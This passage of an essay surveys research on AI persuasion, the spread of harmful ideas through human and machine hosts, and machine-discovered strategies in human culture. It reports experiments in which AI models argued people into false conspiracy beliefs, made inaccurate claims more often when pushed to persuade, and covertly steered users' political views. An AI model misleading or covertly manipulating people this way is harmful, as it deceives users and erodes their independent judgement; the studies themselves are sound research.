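*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

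Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repetition could partly make up for this. If a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of that remains a month later, monthly conversations would hold the person's opinion about 17 points from where it began, measured just after each one. This assumes that the effects add up, which nobody has shown.

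### Whether true claims have an advantage

If vigilance works well, AI should be better at talking people out of false beliefs than into them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three of the four experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

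| Version of GPT-4o | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, truth had no significant advantage on average, but it did have one among the largest changes of mind. With safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Even so, people rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative.

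Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This matters because the most persuasive settings tend to be less accurate. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since instructing another model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive.

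Fact-checking every sentence would not solve the problem. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy theories rose even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate. An AI can describe real government cover-ups, for example, and leave the listener to conclude that an imaginary one is likely.

The choice of model made more difference than the listeners' judgement. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

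After a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims, people in the first experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start. AI can also help while a rumour is still forming. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) studied people who held conspiracy beliefs in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). A conversation with an AI reduced those beliefs more than a fact sheet or an unrelated chat did. Some but not all analyses also found less belief in other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

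### From opinions to actions

People may be more careful when they act than when they give an opinion, so studies that measure only changes of opinion could overstate how well AI persuades. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

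The strategies that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. So the AI was largely getting people to act on views they already held. This could still be dangerous where many people hold a harmful belief but do not act on it.

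AI was more effective than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, but that is a small sacrifice, as is a signature. None of these experiments shows that AI could talk people into something as painful as bloodletting. Some evidence also suggests that people take more care in public than in private. When Costello and colleagues asked people to write mock social media posts, an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory reduced the share willing to post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. An AI that argued for the theory raised that share by 9 points at most. Although the posts were not real, one would expect this pattern if people care about their reputation for telling the truth.

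In everyday use, people rarely ask a chatbot to change their politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. In a yes-or-no vote, the quiet version would have shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open one by 21.

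Much of the gap arose because 40% of the people in the quiet group never saw the subject mentioned, but this cannot explain all of it. Being in this group raised the chance of at least one persuasive exchange by 51 percentage points. If each exchange had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the measured effect. The exchanges were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

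Inattention probably contributed more to this result than vigilance did. People found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less inclined to use it again, but they trusted it as much as other people trusted the normal version and sent it about as many messages. Inattention would be weaker protection for someone who asks a chatbot at length about an illness or a divorce, because that person has chosen the subject and wants to be told what to do.

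### When the content is too complex to check

People are best at rejecting ideas that do quick, visible harm or demand a sacrifice for no clear reason. They do worse when the harm is slow, as with heroin, and when an idea feels natural or comes from a trusted source. Complexity also makes ideas harder to judge, because a listener who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot check them and has to judge the speaker instead.

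Human judgement filters out harmful ideas well enough where results come quickly. Boyd and Richerson point out that new ideas spread more readily if people can try them and observe the results. A cook can tell within an hour whether a chatbot's recipe is good, but nobody can try several ways of raising the same child. After a hundred good recipes, the cook may come to trust the chatbot about children too, although the recipes are little evidence that its advice on children is good. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, both towards and away from conspiracy beliefs. Frequent users were harder to persuade, which suggests that experience can also make people more careful.

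A second opinion helps if it is independent. Suppose someone has no idea whether a claim is true, and three friends who are each right 70% of the time all say that it is. If they reached their views separately, the claim is about 93% likely to be true. If they all got their answer from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, the claim is only 70% likely to be true. Scott-Phillips reports that people are not very sensitive to this difference, perhaps because human minds evolved for small groups, where it is easier to know who heard what from whom. So a population that relies on a few AI systems could become very confident of a mistake, even if everyone in it asks around.

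Societies can check some things that individuals cannot. Louis showed that bloodletting failed against pneumonia by counting outcomes in enough patients, which took no special insight into the human body. The same approach could test an AI system's advice on health, money or schooling, as long as some people do not follow it and can serve as a comparison. Even then, people can take a long time to accept the results. A leading medical textbook still recommended bloodletting in 1923, almost a century after Louis's work.

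## The limit set by dependence on human hosts

An idea that quickly killed nearly everyone who adopted it would soon have no one left to spread it. Bloodletting could last for more than 2,000 years partly because most patients survived it. The argument about AI depends on this host-dependence limit being real, since it claims that machines could remove it. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit's main evidence for the limit is the cattle-killing of 1856–57.

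### The cattle-killing

The Xhosa lived in what is now the Eastern Cape region of South Africa. By the 1850s they had resisted the Cape Colony for nearly eighty years and lost much of their land. In the war of 1850–53, British troops burned their crops and took their cattle. Then a ship carrying Friesian bulls brought lungsickness to southern Africa. This disease slowly suffocated cattle, had no cure and could go unnoticed in a herd for more than a year. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 animals.

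In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said that two men, long dead, had spoken to her in the fields. They told her that if the Xhosa killed all their cattle, which witchcraft had defiled, and stopped planting crops, the dead would rise and healthy cattle would replace the old ones. King Sarhili believed her and told people to obey. The historian Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85% of adult men did. Over thirteen months they killed some 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home to look for food. Almost all the remaining Xhosa land went to white settlers and the colonial government's African allies.

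The order of events does not seem to support Kulveit's conclusion that the belief destroyed its hosts and died with their community. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, reports that the dead were supposed to rise in mid-August 1856 and did not. Further disappointments followed in November, January and February, and the movement ended in May 1857. Each time, Nongqawuse and her uncle blamed the minority who had kept their cattle, saying that the new herds could not rise until the last of the old ones were dead. This excuse sustained the belief for nine months after its first failure.

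A rough calculation suggests that deaths alone did not end the belief. Peires says that about 80% of the Xhosa were dead or homeless by the end. If that 80% is the 40,000 who starved and the 40,000 who left, the population had been about 100,000, of whom about 85,000 lived in believing households. Even if everyone who starved was a believer, some 45,000 believers survived. If deaths had been the only cause, these survivors would have kept the belief and taught it to their children. They gave it up after they ran out of cattle and of explanations for the failed prophecies.

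Hunger must have made the failures harder to explain away, so the two causes overlap. But the sight of other people's hunger did not always put people off. Chief Feni opposed the killing for almost a year, through the great disappointment of February 1857, and then began to slaughter his own herd in April, when lungsickness reached it. Chief Anta's cattle never caught the disease, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that took no part at all. (Disease was not enough by itself. The neighbouring Mfengu had reported cattle losses of 90% and more, yet nearly all of them refused to kill the rest.)

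The cattle-killing is therefore weak evidence for the host-dependence limit. It better supports the idea that people drop a belief once its predictions for specific dates have failed and they have nothing left to risk on it. A belief in a reward after death cannot fail in this way. A commenter on Kulveit's talk mentions Shakahola, a forest in Kenya where more than 400 followers of a preacher died, many of them after fasting to meet Jesus. Police broke up that group in 2023, while it still had members.

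The deaths of believers also do not stop other people from arriving at a similar idea. In 1855, before Nongqawuse made her prophecy, at least five other prophets had told the Xhosa to kill their cattle. A written record is not enough to revive a belief. Anyone can still read the detailed account of Nongqawuse's vision that W. W. Gqoba published in 1888, but nobody kills cattle because of it.

### The virulence trade-off

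None of this refutes the limit itself, since dead people cannot teach. Biologists have worked out a more exact version for infectious disease, and Kulveit borrows it. *Virulence* is the harm that a pathogen does to its host. Biologists used to expect every disease to become mild eventually, because a pathogen that kills its host also ends its own chance to spread. As *Death is overrated* recounts, Roy Anderson and Robert May replaced this view with a trade-off, in which greater virulence shortens an infection but may also make it more contagious. The usual formula is

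R0 = β(a) / (μ + a + γ)

- R0 is the number of new infections that one infected host causes when nobody else has had the disease.
- a is virulence, measured as the extra death rate among infected hosts.
- β(a) is the rate at which an infected host infects others, which depends on a.
- μ is the death rate from all other causes.
- γ is the rate at which infected hosts recover.

The denominator is the total rate at which an infection can end, so the average infection lasts 1/(μ + a + γ). Suppose μ + γ is 0.1 a day, and that more virulent strains are more contagious but with diminishing returns.

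| Extra death rate per day (a) | New infections per day (β) | Average days infectious | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The middle strain spreads best. The mild one lasts longer but infects few people a day, and the deadly one kills its hosts before they can meet many others.

This result depends on diminishing returns. If contagiousness rose in direct proportion to virulence, with β equal to 4a, the three strains would have R0 values of about 0.7, 2.0 and 3.3, and the deadliest would outcompete the others. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* notes that most models assume diminishing returns but few studies have tested for them.

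The best-known case that fits the theory is myxoma virus, which scientists released in Australia to control rabbits. Longdon, Hadfield and colleagues report in *The Causes and Consequences of Changes in Virulence following Pathogen Host Shifts* (2015) that it first killed up to 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains then became dominant because infected rabbits that lived longer spread the virus to more rabbits. Visher, Evensen and colleagues cite similar evidence from malaria, HIV and a parasite of monarch butterflies in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (2021). They add that myxoma became more virulent again once rabbits had evolved some resistance.

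Comparisons between different pathogens give much less consistent results. Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues (2017), in *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens*, found that slow-growing pathogens were deadlier across 61 species, whereas the trade-off theory usually assumes that fast-growing ones are both more contagious and more harmful. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* found no common pattern across 22 studies of parasites that spread through soil, water or other surroundings. Some pathogens may even benefit from killing their hosts. In an experiment by Longdon and colleagues, a virus spread in 11% of the tubes where healthy flies were kept with live infected ones, and in 80% of those where fly eggs were put in with the corpses of infected flies.

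The trade-off thus describes some diseases well but is a poor general law. The formula is still useful for ideas because it shows how many kinds of harm the limit leaves out. Harm slows an idea's spread only if it shortens the time in which a host passes the idea on, which is why the late harm from heroin hardly slows its spread. The formula also omits harm to people who do not hold the idea. Kulveit accepts this, and says that the worst ideologies that last tend to direct their harm at such people. Slaveholders' beliefs about race, for example, survived for centuries while the enslaved suffered from them.

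The formula also suggests that recovery, which here means ceasing to hold an idea, is a stronger limit than death. People abandon most ideas far more often than they die from them. If harm makes people quit, then γ rises with a, and even a non-fatal harm can stop an idea from spreading. A painful diet loses its followers within weeks without killing anyone. This check depends on people noticing the harm and correctly identifying its cause, which they often fail to do.

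### Adding machine hosts

Suppose now that an idea can spread through people and through machines. Its cultural fitness is

W(a) = h × f(a) + (1 − h) × m

Let a be the harm an idea does to people, and h the share of its spread that depends on them. When the idea spreads through people, the number of new hosts per existing host is f(a), which falls as harm rises. The same number for machines is m, which does not depend on harm to people. A small increase in harm therefore changes the idea's fitness at a rate of h × f′(a), where f′(a) is the slope of f. If people account for a tenth of the spread, selection against harm is a tenth as strong as it would be if the idea spread only through people.

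In one example, an idea's harm cuts its human transmission by 30%, its rival is harmless but otherwise identical, and f(0) and m both equal 1.

| Share of spread that needs people (h) | Fitness of the harmful idea | Loss per round | Hosts after ten rounds, for every 100 of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 15% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 3% | 74 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 100 |

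With only human hosts, the harmful idea has almost disappeared after ten rounds, but with a human share of 10%, it is still three-quarters as common as its rival. If people play no part, the two ideas always spread equally well.

These numbers illustrate Kulveit's point, which I think is right but limited. As the last row shows, the penalty for harm shrinks to zero but never becomes a reward. Machine hosts by themselves can therefore remove the selection against culture that harms people, but they don't create selection in favor of it.

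Harm could help an idea spread only if m rose with a. This could happen if harming people freed resources for copying, as when an idea persuades its followers to spend their savings on computers that spread it further. Suppose the same harm that cuts human transmission by 30% raises machine transmission by 5%. The net effect on fitness is −0.3h + 0.05(1 − h), which is zero when h is one-seventh and positive only when h is lower. At h = 0.1 the harmful version gains 1.5% a round, and with no human share it gains 5%. Even a small gain from harm is enough to matter once people do little of the spreading, although it lasts only while people have resources worth taking. Harm can also lower m, if the people who own the machines delete whatever hurts them.

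The model assumes that human and machine routes are alternatives, but they often follow one another. The recipe for pizza with glue, for example, reached other AI systems through a journalist's article. If every cycle has to include even one human step, fitness is f(a) multiplied by m instead of a weighted average of the two. A 30% loss at the human step then reduces overall fitness by 30%, however many machines handle the idea in between.

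The penalty, however, covers only harm that stops the person from doing that step. Someone who posts a chatbot's advice online has to stay well enough to post it, but if the advice ruins them a year later, the copy on the web is unaffected. To estimate h for a real idea, researchers would therefore have to ask whether it could still spread if people refused to pass it on, and how long each person has to stay healthy and willing for it to spread.

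The estimate also depends on speed. If machines let an idea go through ten rounds in the time that one used to take, and people still account for a tenth of the spread in each round, ten losses of 3% compound to about 26%, nearly as large as the original 30%. Selection against harm would then be weaker per round but not much weaker per year. This assumes that people can keep their share at the faster pace, which would be hard.

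### Hosts that a pathogen does not need

Kulveit compares the move from human to machine hosts to a virus that jumps between species. If a virus spreads mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, selection does not limit how deadly it is to the second. Rabies, for example, kills almost everyone who falls ill with it but persists because it spreads among dogs, bats and other animals. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay about AI characters that spread between users, offers a similar intuition, that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals.

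But losing the limit does not determine how much harm follows. Longdon and colleagues injected a virus from one species of fruit fly into 48 species. It caused no extra deaths over 20 days in some species but killed about 90% of the flies within four days in two others. Some new hosts fared worse than the original host and some fared better, with no trend towards greater harm in more distant relatives. Closely related species had similar outcomes, which suggests that the harm depended mostly on the biology of the new host. A pathogen with no history in a species can be anything from harmless to lethal there, as would be expected if selection had favoured neither sparing nor harming that species.

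Leggett and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing, among 61 pathogens, those that need human beings to complete their life cycle with those that do not. If dependence on people restrained harm, the pathogens that need people should kill a smaller share of those they infect. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. With so few species, most of them bacteria, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, but it does make a very strong one less likely.

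Surveys of human infections from animals look more alarming. *Bats host the most virulent—but not the most dangerous—zoonotic viruses* (Guth, Mollentze and colleagues, 2022) covers 89 viruses that people have caught from mammals or birds. About a third had caused no recorded deaths, but about 42% had killed at least a tenth of the people known to have caught them.

However, these viruses are a biased sample. In *Emerging pathogen evolution*, Bonneaud and Longdon (2020) suggest that new infections seem unusually virulent largely because mild ones go unnoticed. Suppose 1,000 animal viruses infect people, and 20 of them cause severe disease. If doctors identify 80% of the severe ones and 1% of the mild ones, they will know of 16 severe viruses and about 10 mild ones. More than 60% of the known viruses will be severe, compared with 2% of all 1,000.

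Many infections probably go undetected. *A strategy to assess spillover risk of bat SARS-related coronaviruses* estimates that these viruses infect about 66,000 people a year in Southeast Asia, mostly without detection. Missed infections are not always mild. According to *Estimating undetected Ebola spillovers*, at least half of Ebola's spillovers from animals to people have gone unnoticed because most led to few or no further cases, even though the people infected may well have died.

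Another weakness of the intuition about pandemics is that the viruses that killed millions of people, though they came from animals, were by then spreading from person to person. Guth and colleagues found that 71% of the viruses they studied had never been reported to spread this way, and that more than 60% had caused fewer than 50 deaths since 1950. SARS-CoV-2 killed about 2% of those known to have caught it, but with people as its main hosts it had caused more than four million deaths by July 2021. Pandemics are therefore better evidence of how much harm a pathogen can do while it depends on people than of what happens when it doesn't.

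Biology suggests one way machine culture could harm people even if nothing rewards harm. Alizon (2023), in *Predicting the virulence of future emerging zoonotic viruses*, explains that a virus poorly adapted to people may be very mild, if the immune system clears it at once, or very severe, if it sets off a violent immune reaction. Bats seem to tolerate fast-multiplying viruses that can overwhelm a human body. Ideas that had spread for a long time among machines might affect people in a similar way. An AI system does not get tired, lonely or frightened, so a relentless style of argument would do it no damage, but a person exposed to it for hours might suffer. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by comparing how people respond to messages that have passed through many machines and to messages that have passed through many people.

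### Competition between groups

Ideas can also ruin a society without killing many of the people who believe in them. A custom that makes people refuse to fight, store grain or trust strangers may destroy a group even if it harms no individual believer. In *cultural group selection*, customs spread because the groups that hold them do better than other groups. This requires lasting differences between groups that affect which ones prosper. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich distinguishes three ways it can work. A group with useful customs may have more children, defeat and absorb its neighbours, or attract imitators.

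The Xhosa suffered something like the second. After the cattle-killing, land passed to settlers and to African allies of the colony, who had not taken part. But the Xhosa had already given up the belief by then, so losing the land played no part in ending it.

Customs usually spread slowly through conquest. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea destroyed or scattered their neighbours to estimate that a useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. They thought this too slow to explain rapid cultural change, but fast enough to help explain the growth of complex societies over thousands of years.

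Simple arithmetic shows why it takes so long. Suppose a custom completely protects groups from destruction, 10% of the groups without it disappear in each 25-year generation, and surviving groups of both kinds fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The custom would then take about 42 generations, or more than 1,000 years, to spread from 10% of all groups to 90%. If 20% of the unprotected groups disappeared in each generation, it would take about 500 years.

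Groups must stay different for all that time, and migration tends to make them alike. If two groups exchange 10% of their members every generation, and newcomers keep their old customs, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth each time, and about a tenth of it remains after 250 years. Supporters of the theory reply that newcomers usually adopt local customs, because people copy the majority and punish those who stand out. This reply is reasonable for visible customs, such as how to share meat, but weaker for private beliefs.

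Some critics doubt that the process should be called selection. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that groups do not copy themselves with small random changes over many rounds, as genes do, and that talk of selection adds little to an ordinary history of conquest. The objection matters less here than in debates about human nature, because harmful customs can disappear along with the societies that hold them whether or not we call the process selection.

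A more serious difficulty is that a group can outcompete others without promoting human welfare. A society that trains every boy for war and works its captives to death may defeat gentler neighbours and impose its customs on them. Competition between groups therefore limits harmful customs that weaken a group but encourages those that strengthen it at its members' expense.

### A merging world culture

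Robin Hanson argues that this check had weakened long before AI. A few centuries ago, the world had many small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war often destroyed those whose customs served them badly. Trade, schools and mass media have since merged small cultures into national ones, and educated people across the world now share many norms. Rich societies also seldom collapse, so on Hanson's account competition between cultures now removes fewer mistakes. Meanwhile, people change their norms faster than their ancestors did, often because activists persuade them to.

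The loss of variety could be large. Suppose each society has a 1% chance per generation of trying some better alternative to a common custom. Among 1,000 separate societies, about ten will try it, and the others can watch what happens. With only five societies, the chance that any of them will try it is about 5%. And if all five make the same mistake, there is no other society left to show them a better way by outliving or outcompeting them.

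The New Guinea estimate raises a problem for this account. If conquest took 500 years or more to spread one custom, it could not have corrected many mistakes in the century or two since cultures began to merge, so losing it should not have made much difference yet. Hanson could answer that slow correction was good enough when customs also changed slowly. In that case, the speed of change would be a larger part of the problem than the merging of cultures.

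Another reply is that societies can imitate one another, which works much faster than conquest and does not require any society to collapse. Governments copied vaccination programmes and bans on indoor smoking from one another within decades. A connected world makes copying easier. But copying works best where results appear quickly and can be counted, and people who imitate a rich country may adopt its small family sizes as well as its clinics. Hanson himself thinks selection still works well for technology and business methods, where firms can fail.

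The two sides also use different standards. Hanson judges by whether a people and its culture survive, and by that standard the end of constant famine and war removed a useful check on customs. The other side judges by welfare, and the same change was good by that standard because it spared enormous numbers of people an early death. Peasants whose customs were well tested by disaster did not necessarily live well. The check whose loss Hanson regrets may have kept societies going without doing much to make their members' lives good. If so, its decline is a worse sign for the year 2300 than for people alive now.

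### When groups favour one way of using AI over another

Competition between groups may still affect how people use AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models people who use AI as a *complement*, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, and people who use it as a *substitute*, letting it produce most of the work.

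In each round of the model, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few surpass that person by luck or experiment, and people in the next round learn from those few. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces the average shortfall and makes results more alike, and that substitution has both effects more strongly.

An example with made-up starting values shows the consequence. In a population of 1,000, let the typical shortfall without AI be 5 points and the spread of results be 1. Following one of the settings that Zhong and colleagues use, complements cut the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, and substitutes cut both by half. In the formula they use for learning, this gives:

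| Everyone's habit | Average skill, compared with the best person in the last round | Rise in the best skill per round |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −4.4 | 2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | 3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | 1.2 |

A person who wants to do well today does best by using AI as a substitute, because the average result is then closest to the best. But a population that uses AI this way improves slowly, since hardly anyone produces something unusually good for the rest to learn from. In simulations that started with one person in ten using AI, the population that used it as a complement overtook the population that used it as a substitute after 18 rounds.

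When everyone could copy everyone else, substitution always took over, because people compared their skill with that of someone chosen at random, and those who used AI as a substitute usually came out ahead. The result changed when Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups and had 85% of encounters take place within a group. In the run they show, substitution could not spread quickly into the group that used AI as a complement. That group had time to pull ahead, and the other groups then copied its habit. Over 100 runs with somewhat different settings, this happened reliably only when more than about 90% of learning took place within groups.

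This is group selection by imitation, which does not require any group to die out. However, it does require strong boundaries between groups, and people who learn from the whole internet do not have them. If Hanson is right that cultures have merged, the conditions for the better outcome are already rare. The model also leaves out the drawbacks of boundaries, since a group that learns little from outsiders will be slow to find out that one of its customs is harmful.

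The result depends on the model's assumptions, and Zhong and colleagues say that the model has little direct evidence behind it. They also say that AI might speed up learning so much that skill reaches a very high level before the loss of variety matters. Later AI systems might also add variety instead of reducing it. The model measures skill, not welfare. A population that stops improving at music or essay-writing has lost something, but its members may be no worse off than before.

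Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping organisations distinct and training many specialised AI models on different data, instead of a few general ones on similar data. The second proposal seems more important to me. Separate groups of people will keep little variety if they all take suggestions from the same model, while people who mix freely could still learn different things from different models.

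## Machines that create and pass on culture

Zhong and colleagues model AI as a tool that changes how people learn from one another, but AI systems can also invent cultural variants and teach them to people. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that machines now affect variation, transmission and selection, the three parts of any evolutionary process. Recommender systems, which rank posts and products, mostly affect selection.

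Machines add new variants in at least two ways. Some learn by trial and error on a scale no person could match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no records of human play and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Others recombine what people have made, as when an image generator draws an armchair in the shape of an avocado.

Machines also pass on cultural variants. A chatbot can teach a student algebra or help revive a language that few people still speak. It can also erode a culture, because models perform poorly in languages with little training data, and speakers who let a model edit their writing may lose what is distinctive about it. Brinkmann and colleagues add that people and machines have different biases. Machines might therefore preserve some variants that people would forget, while other variants might be lost in transmission between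 people and machines.

The framework identifies where machines act on culture, but not whether this helps or harms people. A machine-made variant could spread because it helps people, spread whether or not it helps them, or fail to spread even though it would help. Experiments have produced examples of all three.

### A better strategy that people lost

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, tested whether people would keep a machine's solution to a puzzle. Their 177 participants moved around a network of six points joined by arrows, and following an arrow changed their score by between −100 and +140 points. After watching an animation of the previous player's moves on the same network, they had 15 seconds to choose eight moves of their own. The researchers ran two chains of eight players on each of 800 networks, one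 with only human players and one with an algorithm as the second player.

People tend to stop considering a route once it involves a large loss, even if bigger gains lie beyond it. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite tendency, but tuned it to play about as well as a person overall. On networks where the human tendency lowers scores, the person who came right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same place in an all-human chain. People learning from one another took about eight generations to gain that much. The next person's advantage was only 13 points, which could be chance, and later players had none.

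Players seem to have replaced the algorithm's uncomfortable moves with more familiar ones, until little of its strategy was left. When solutions had the same score, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human ones. They also copied less from human solutions that included large losses. Distrust of machines cannot explain why the strategy was lost, because nobody knew whether the previous player was human.

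Here, cultural attraction worked against a helpful variant. Every solution had exactly one learner, so none could spread more than another, and the whole loss came from changes made in copying. A simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues suggests that the gain would last if algorithms kept reappearing along the chain. People would then benefit while the algorithms were present but would never permanently adopt the strategy.

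### A strategy that lasted

A later experiment had a different result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, recruited 1,155 people for a similar game with ten moves. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach seven gains of 400, for a total of 2,650. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000.

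The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. The machines had trained on 1,000 networks and found the best strategy in under five minutes. None of the 195 people in the first generation found it. In the 15 all-human populations, one person out of 600 found it, and four others then learned it from that person, directly or through others.

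From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. About 87% chose the highest scorer. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a machine, although they did not know which players were machines.

In nine of the 15 mixed populations, the strategy survived in every later generation. In the other six, some people learned it but it later disappeared. The mixed populations' average lead over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last, three generations later. People did more than copy moves, since every network was new to them, and in each generation between 30% and 50% described the strategy in writing.

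Three conditions seem to matter for a machine's discovery to last among people. It must be hard for people to find alone, or the machine adds nothing. People must be able to learn it and pass it on, and it must be visibly better than what they already do. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help but could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Simulations that varied the conditions separately gave consistent results. Good strategies died out if they were hard to pass on or if scores were too noisy for learners to tell who was doing well.

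The 2022 algorithm did not fully meet the last two conditions. It played no better than people overall, its solutions were hard to copy, and learners could not choose whom to watch. But the two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

Even a strategy that meets all three conditions can die out by chance in a small group. Suppose only one of eight players still has it. Each learner sees five of the eight, so each has a 62.5% chance of seeing that player. If every learner who sees this high scorer copies them, and 40% of those learners pick up the strategy, each learner has a 25% chance of acquiring it. There is then about a 10% chance that none of the eight learners acquires it. With two such players, the chance of losing the strategy falls to about 3%. A discovery that reaches millions of people through a chatbot is much less likely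 to be lost this way.

This experiment is the clearest case of a machine-made variant spreading because it helps people. Players whose strategies worked better tended to attract more learners, and the covariance was strongly positive. But the researchers had designed the game to produce this result by displaying everyone's scores and paying players partly according to how well their learners did, so nobody gained by teaching badly.

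### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go shows a similar process outside the laboratory. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo estimated that a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing its 37th move in the second game.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe a study that used a stronger program to judge moves made by professional players since 1950. The quality of the players' decisions hardly improved until 2016, then rose suddenly. The 2022 experiment's report describes another comparison, covering 300 years of human games. Players' choices had long been moving towards those of such a program, but did so much faster after 2017, when programs of this kind became available to the public.

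Using a program to evaluate players who learned from similar programs is somewhat circular, since a player could score well by memorising the program's moves. But these programs beat the best human players, so their evaluations are a good standard. Memorising also cannot explain why players began to make moves unlike both earlier human play and AlphaGo's.

In Go, unlike in the network game, one player's gain is another's loss. A new opening spreads because it helps the players who adopt it first, but once everyone knows it, the average professional still wins half their games. Players may enjoy the deeper game, or they may resent the hours of study they now need to keep up. So a machine's discovery can spread because it helps individual users, even if it doesn't make them better off as a group. The same would be true of a machine-designed tactic for winning elections or outbidding rivals,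 which could also harm people who never use it.

Some machine discoveries help people without becoming human skills. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than biologists can, but they have not learned to do it themselves by studying its predictions. They use the results and depend on the program for more. A culture that includes machines can therefore keep methods that people cannot learn and so could not preserve on their own. If AlphaFold's methods were harmful, people could drop them only by no longer using the program.

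### Practices without a score

In the network game, learners see each strategy's total score. If they saw only the score after the first three moves, the best strategy would be down 150 points, while the short-sighted one could be up 600. Anyone who copied the apparent leader would reject the strategy the machine discovered. A strategy that earned points early and lost far more later would look best of all. Heroin can mislead a new user's friends in the same way, because they see the pleasure before the harm.

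Taking a machine's advice on diet, money or raising children is closer to this version of the game, because no one publishes how well each neighbour does on average. New values are even harder to judge, because people who adopt them, like the man who took up the exercise regime, then use those values to judge the results.

These experiments show that people can quickly adopt an unfamiliar practice when a trustworthy score favors it, but not that they will sort good machine-made values from bad ones. Since 87% of players chose the highest scorer, a misleading score would presumably have attracted them too, although in the game they would soon have noticed that their own points did not rise.

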